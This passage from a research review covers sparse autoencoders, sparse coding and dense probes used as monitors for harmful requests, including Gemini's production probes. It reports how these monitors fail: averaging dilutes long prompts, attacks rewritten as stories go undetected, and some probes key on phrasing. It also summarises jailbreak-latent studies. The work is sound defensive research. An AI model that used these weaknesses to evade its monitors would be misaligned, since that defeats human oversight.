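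These classifiers also use all the latents instead of a chosen few, so they don't test the hypothesis about small feature sets. Sparsity may still have contributed to the gains, because SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty gave about the same accuracy as the original outputs. Olson and colleagues add that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original outputs.

### Marks's objection and Nanda's answer

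In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that they provide little evidence about whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of its latents might generalise no better than a dense one. He thought the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he had seen only weak arguments that they do.

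Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people read the descriptions of the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. He and others had done something similar with a classifier that relied on gender to infer people's professions from their biographies. They removed its gender-related latents without needing data in which gender and profession were unrelated. Marks conceded that this evidence had since weakened, because deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

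Nanda answered that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. Other attempts to use them had failed, the latents had known defects such as absorption, and the few successes seemed contrived. He also argued that the gap itself counts against SAEs, because detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. He would have been satisfied with a score slightly below the dense probe's, but he took a large gap as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

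Marks is right that a probe on 20 latents tests two things at once. His objection applies less to the reconstruction result, because the probe in that test could use every active latent and still lost accuracy on new prompts. The SAE had lost or distorted information that a simple classifier could otherwise use.

Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried a version of his fairer test, with a language model in place of people. For three tasks on which SAE probes generalised badly, the model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUC on new data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks. In the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of data. For "living room", choosing latents by meaning would have kept the one that fails on French.

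Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. A latent that matched the model's concept exactly would then misclassify some prompts according to those labels, even though it explained the model faithfully. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. None of these probing studies ran that test, so they show more about how useful latents are for classification than about how well they describe the model.

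### Dense probes on unfamiliar datasets

The dense probe's near-perfect score is unusual. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained dense probes on one set of harmful questions and one set of harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but between 0% and 43% accurate on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, which they were not trained on.

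The researchers then changed only the content of harmful requests, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these harmless versions as harmful, with an accuracy of 8% to 37%. When they also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased.

The contrast with the DeepMind study comes partly from the different measures. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks the prompts, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off. If the scores of all new prompts shift downwards, a probe can rank them perfectly and still miss every harmful one. But the bread questions show that the cut-off wasn't the only problem. The training data probably mattered too, since Smith and colleagues removed formatting cues and included both disguised harmful requests and harmless tasks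 built around harmful text.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of new data more systematically, with 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. Each dataset in turn served as the test set for probes trained on the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets, where a probe on all of an SAE's latents scored 0.838.

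On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed, with an accuracy of 76.2% for the latents and 68.3% for the dense probe. These accuracies depend on the cut-off, and a badly placed one may explain much of the reversal. The dense probe's accuracy was much lower on Gemma than on Llama, even though its best AUC was slightly higher, at 0.920.

Fomin also checked which latents the classifier relies on only because of particular datasets. If latent $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ is left out, its retention is

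$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A latent's retention is the fraction of its weight that remains when one dataset is left out, so a latent whose weight falls from 2 to 0.06 has a retention of 0.03. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. Removing the 14 shortcuts on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other latents carried similar information. The shortcuts were misleading as explanations but did not cause the drop in performance on new datasets.

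### Monitoring in 2026

Google has since used dense probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations the model computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model check each prompt.

The hardest distribution shift was in prompt length. Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, but users may submit whole code repositories. The table gives error rates in percent.

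| Monitor | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

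The first probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful request. Taking the maximum avoids this but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens will set off a false alarm about 59% of the time. The window probe averages within each group of 10 tokens, so one stray high score has less effect.

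The successful probe's output therefore depends on a sparse set of text positions, but the probe is dense at each position, where it uses the whole activation vector. None of the probes in the study used SAE latents.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked only the 8% or so of prompts where the probe's result was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. When another model disguised attacks by rewriting them as stories, the window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

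To make the activations easier to read, David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, follow the user's message with a short instruction to classify it. They apply the probe to the activations at that instruction, then discard the instruction. This raised the AUC by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of training. In two of the three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

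Sparse latents are also used in production. The Japanese company Rakuten uses SAE probes to detect personal information in text handled by its AI agents, according to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked on the system, reports that these probes generalised from artificial training data to real data much better than other probes. Latents may be better at detecting names and addresses than harmful intent, since a few words are usually enough to identify a name or address.

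Latents can also help explain how training data misleads a dense or sparse monitor, as with the question marks. To explain individual warnings, Fomin multiplies each latent's contribution to the score by its retention, so that latents tied to one dataset count for less. This changed the top 20 latents for 98% of the prompts tested. Fomin has not yet tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate or useful.

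## Sparse codes on new combinations of familiar features

Probes that read SAE latents usually did worse than dense probes on unfamiliar data, including disguised harmful requests. A few features might still be enough to describe what a model represents. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues argue that a good sparse description can exist even when an SAE fails to find it. They studied inputs that combine familiar features in new ways. For example, a language model may have read many poems and many requests for malware, but never a request for malware written as a poem.

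### Two ways to find the active features

Suppose a model represents $n$ features, each with its own direction $w_j$ in an activation space of $d$ dimensions. If feature $j$ has strength $z_j$, the activation is $y=\sum_j z_jw_j$, or $y=Wz$, where the matrix $W$ of directions is called the dictionary. When $n$ is larger than $d$, which researchers call superposition, infinitely many choices of $z$ produce the same $y$. But if only a few features are active at once, there may be only one sparse $z$ that produces $y$.

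An SAE's encoder estimates all the strengths in one pass, with weights it learned from training data. Sparse coding has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the code $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|y-Wh\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|h_j|.$$

This is the lasso, with the dictionary's directions as the predictors and the activation's coordinates as the outcomes. An algorithm called ISTA starts from $h=0$ and repeats a simple step. If strengths cannot be negative, the step is

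$$h\;\leftarrow\;\max\!\big(0,\;h+\eta W^\top(y-Wh)-\eta\lambda\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The vector $y-Wh$ is the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained. The step raises the latents whose directions match that remainder, then pulls every latent towards zero. Barin Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, a faster version of the same method.

### Three features in two dimensions

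Take the directions $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(0,1)$ and $w_3=(-0.6,-0.8)$. In the training data, feature 2 occurs with feature 1 and with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together.

An encoder can compute features 1 and 3 from the first coordinate alone. In the training data, $y_1$ equals $z_1$ when features 1 and 2 are active, and $-0.6z_3$ when features 2 and 3 are active. The latents $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y_1/0.6)$ therefore equal $z_1$ and $z_3$ on all the training data. For feature 2, suppose the encoder uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$, which is correct when feature 1 is present but too low when feature 3 is present.

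When features 1 and 3 occur together, each with strength 1, the activation is $(0.4,-0.8)$. The table compares the encoder with sparse coding, which uses the true dictionary, $\eta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.01$.

| Code | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One-pass encoder | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse coding, 1 step | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sparse coding, 10 steps | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
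| Sparse coding, 20 steps | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |

The encoder misses feature 3 because feature 1 offsets its contribution to the first coordinate, which never happened in training. Sparse coding finds both features because raising its estimate of one leaves a larger remainder for the other to fit. The penalty lowers both estimates from 1 to 0.975. Sparse coding must forbid negative strengths here, since otherwise $0.4w_1-0.8w_2$ would fit the activation with a smaller penalty.

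A linear probe has the same problem. A probe for whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5 has to put its cut-off at $y_1=0.5$, which makes no errors in training. If the strengths in the new pair are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this probe misses 58% of the cases where feature 1 exceeds 0.5, so if feature 1 were a sign of danger, the probe would classify those inputs as safe.

Part of the problem is that the encoder is too simple. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved that an SAE encoder cannot infer sparse codes accurately even in some cases where other methods can. But a more powerful encoder is not enough. When Barin Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the encoder in their three-feature example, it recovered the training pairs almost perfectly but still encoded the new pair as one of the training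 pairs.

### When sparse coding can work

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a condition for success. In plain words, two different sparse codes must never produce the same activation, or nearly the same one. If each code has at most $k$ active features, their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. The dictionary therefore has to roughly preserve the length of every vector $v$ with that many nonzero entries:

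$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2\le\|Wv\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|v\|^2,$$

for some sufficiently small $\delta$. The three-feature example fails this test, because $0.6w_1+0.8w_2+w_3=0$, and is solvable only because strengths can't be negative.

Random directions usually meet the condition if the number of dimensions is at least a small multiple of $k\ln(n/k)$. For a million features with 100 active at once, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 920. Reading every feature with a linear function would take about 20,000 dimensions, according to a bound from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). Both figures ignore constant factors. A typical language model's activations have about 4,000 dimensions, so they could in principle hold features that sparse coding can recover but linear probes cannot. No one knows whether real activations are sparse enough for this.

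### Tests on held-out combinations

For their main experiments, Barin Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations by giving each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1 and mixing the features with a random matrix. The task was to tell whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. In training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list. In the out-of-distribution test, it appeared only with features from the second half, which had appeared in training but never with feature 1.

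They trained the same kind of classifier on each method's codes. After matching each latent to one feature, they also measured how well the codes correlated with the features' true strengths. The table shows results for 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, with at least 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Correlation with true strengths, familiar combinations | Accuracy, new combinations |
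|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | about 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe | – | 0.68 |
| SAEs | below 0.1 to 0.45 | below 0.68 |

Most methods classified familiar combinations accurately once there were enough dimensions, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed much of the difference. More training data did not help the SAEs much, and one design (JumpReLU) got worse.

Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the task is solvable, but nobody has the true dictionary of a language model. With up to 500 features, sparse coding with a learned dictionary beat the linear probe, 0.92 to 0.83, but it fell behind at larger scales. With 10,000 features, its codes correlated at only about 0.3 with the true strengths. It failed about equally on familiar and new combinations, so the failure came from a bad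 dictionary rather than the change of data.

### Keeping the SAE's dictionary

An SAE could fail because its encoder picks the wrong latents or because its dictionary has the wrong directions. To test which, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the encoder's own output. Both versions gave about the same codes as the encoder, and their correlations were roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. They concluded that the dictionary is the main problem.

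The conference proceedings abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives the opposite diagnosis, identifying one-pass encoding as the main cause. It reports that inference for each input helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The full paper better supports the dictionary explanation, although one appendix also reports consistent gains from replacing the encoder. Tuning the penalty also helped somewhat. With 5,000 features, it raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some designs, compared with roughly 0.95 for the true dictionary.

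The TopK design is an exception. With 100 features, its directions were close to the true ones (average cosine similarity 0.93), and FISTA with this dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the latents that the TopK encoder activated were correct, so the encoder seems to be the weaker part in this case. With 5,000 features, the dictionary was also poor, and only 3% of the active latents were correct even though L0 had the right value.

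The experiments also do not test feature absorption, an error caused by sparsity itself. The sparse-coding objective also penalises absolute activations, so it favours a dictionary that merges "snake" with "starts with S". Running more steps for each input would not undo this, because the absorbed code is the correct solution to the problem as stated. The artificial data had no such hierarchy among features, since the researchers chose the active features at random apart from the held-out combinations.

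### Evidence from language models

Barin Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using standard text-classification tasks. They did not hold out combinations of features in those tests, so the evidence about new combinations comes entirely from synthetic data.

Other work on language models suggests that the encoder matters too. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, found that searching for a code for each input gave better reconstructions than the encoder did with the same dictionary. But a better reconstruction may still use the wrong features. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that relying less on one-pass encoding reduced several defects, including feature absorption. The snake example suggests that this change cannot remove absorption entirely if the objective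 stays the same.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, changed both how codes are inferred and how the dictionary is learned. Their method infers each input's code through repeated steps, uses those codes to update the dictionary, and corrects for the slow learning of rare features, which ordinary training updates less often. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat the SAEs they tested at detecting concepts from single latents and at changing one attribute without affecting others. With 524,000 latents, it matched a published SAE at detecting concepts after about 6 million training tokens, while the published SAE used 8 billion. These results are the best evidence so far that better sparse coding helps on a real model, but the tests did not use unseen combinations of features either.

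Sparse coding is also slower. FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 steps per input, where an SAE encoder takes one.

### More active latents on unfamiliar inputs

If an SAE's encoder can encode unfamiliar activations incorrectly, its latents may not show what the model is doing on those inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found that unfamiliar inputs activate more SAE latents. The paper interprets the extra latents as spurious concepts that the model uses when an input confuses it, but they could also be encoder errors.

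They first trained a small character-level version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos. They then added one typo to each of a chosen share of the words and counted how many different latents were active at least once in the text. The count rose steadily as more words had typos, and it was nearly 30% higher than on clean text when every word had one.

They also defined an energy score for an activation $x$ with latents $z$ and reconstruction $\hat x$:

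$$F(x)=\frac1s\,\|x-\hat x\|^2+\sum_i z_i\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the SAE's median error on its training data, and $p_i$ is the share of that data on which latent $i$ was active. A latent with strength 1 adds about 4.6 to the score if it was active on 1% of the training data and nothing if it was active on half. The average score was 528 on clean stories, 558 on modern poetry, 569 on stories with typos in half the words, and 600 on Shakespeare.

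In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0% and increased the number of active latents. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions from the training data, typos in 75% of the words lowered accuracy only from 53.7% to 46.3% and increased the number of active latents by up to 10.2%. Part of the larger drop may therefore come from typos that disrupt recall of memorised questions.

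For jailbreaks, the researchers compared prompts that got Llama to comply with prompts that it refused. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active at the end of a successful prompt and 5.3 at the end of an unsuccessful one. Some difference is inevitable because the researchers chose these latents for their correlation with success. Successful prompts also activated more latents overall, which is better evidence of a difference.

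### Is the change in the model or in the encoder?

The falling exam scores show that typos affect the model itself, but not that it uses more concepts, because the number of active latents also depends on the SAE. Suresh and colleagues used one-pass encoders with an L1 penalty, which can activate extra latents when an activation is merely unusual. Suppose two latents have unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and each is active only if its direction's dot product with the activation exceeds 0.7. An activation of length 1 along the first direction triggers only the first latent. At length 1.5, the dot product with the second direction is 0.9, so both latents are active although the model still represents one feature.

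The dictionary could also be responsible. If typos produce directions it lacks, even perfect inference might need several latents to approximate each one. Reconstruction error rose along with the number of latents, which is consistent with this. Retraining the SAEs from different random weights gave nearly the same results, but those SAEs had the same design and training data, so they could share the fault.

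Two experiments would help separate these causes. Running sparse coding with the same dictionary would show how much of the increase comes from the encoder. Training a new SAE on text with typos would show how much comes from missing directions. Any remaining increase would be better evidence about the model, though the extra latents might describe the typos rather than indicate that the model is confused. In Llama, typos can also split words into more tokens, which gives more latents a chance to activate.

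Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to move the values of these latents on successful jailbreaks towards their averages on refused ones. The jailbreak success rate on held-out prompts fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on MMLU barely changed and the model refused slightly fewer harmless prompts. But those averages probably also reflect the model's decision to refuse, so the training may have taught refusal directly instead of removing a distraction.

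The same method raised accuracy on questions about faulty speech transcripts from 49.5% to 58.3%. Accuracy on clean text also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the gain may have come from general practice at the task.

The energy score can still serve as a warning, whatever causes it to rise. When 20% of the words in stories had typos, it distinguished the altered text from clean text with an AUC of 0.815. A standard measure of how far activations lie from the training data, which needs no SAE, had an AUC of 0.762.
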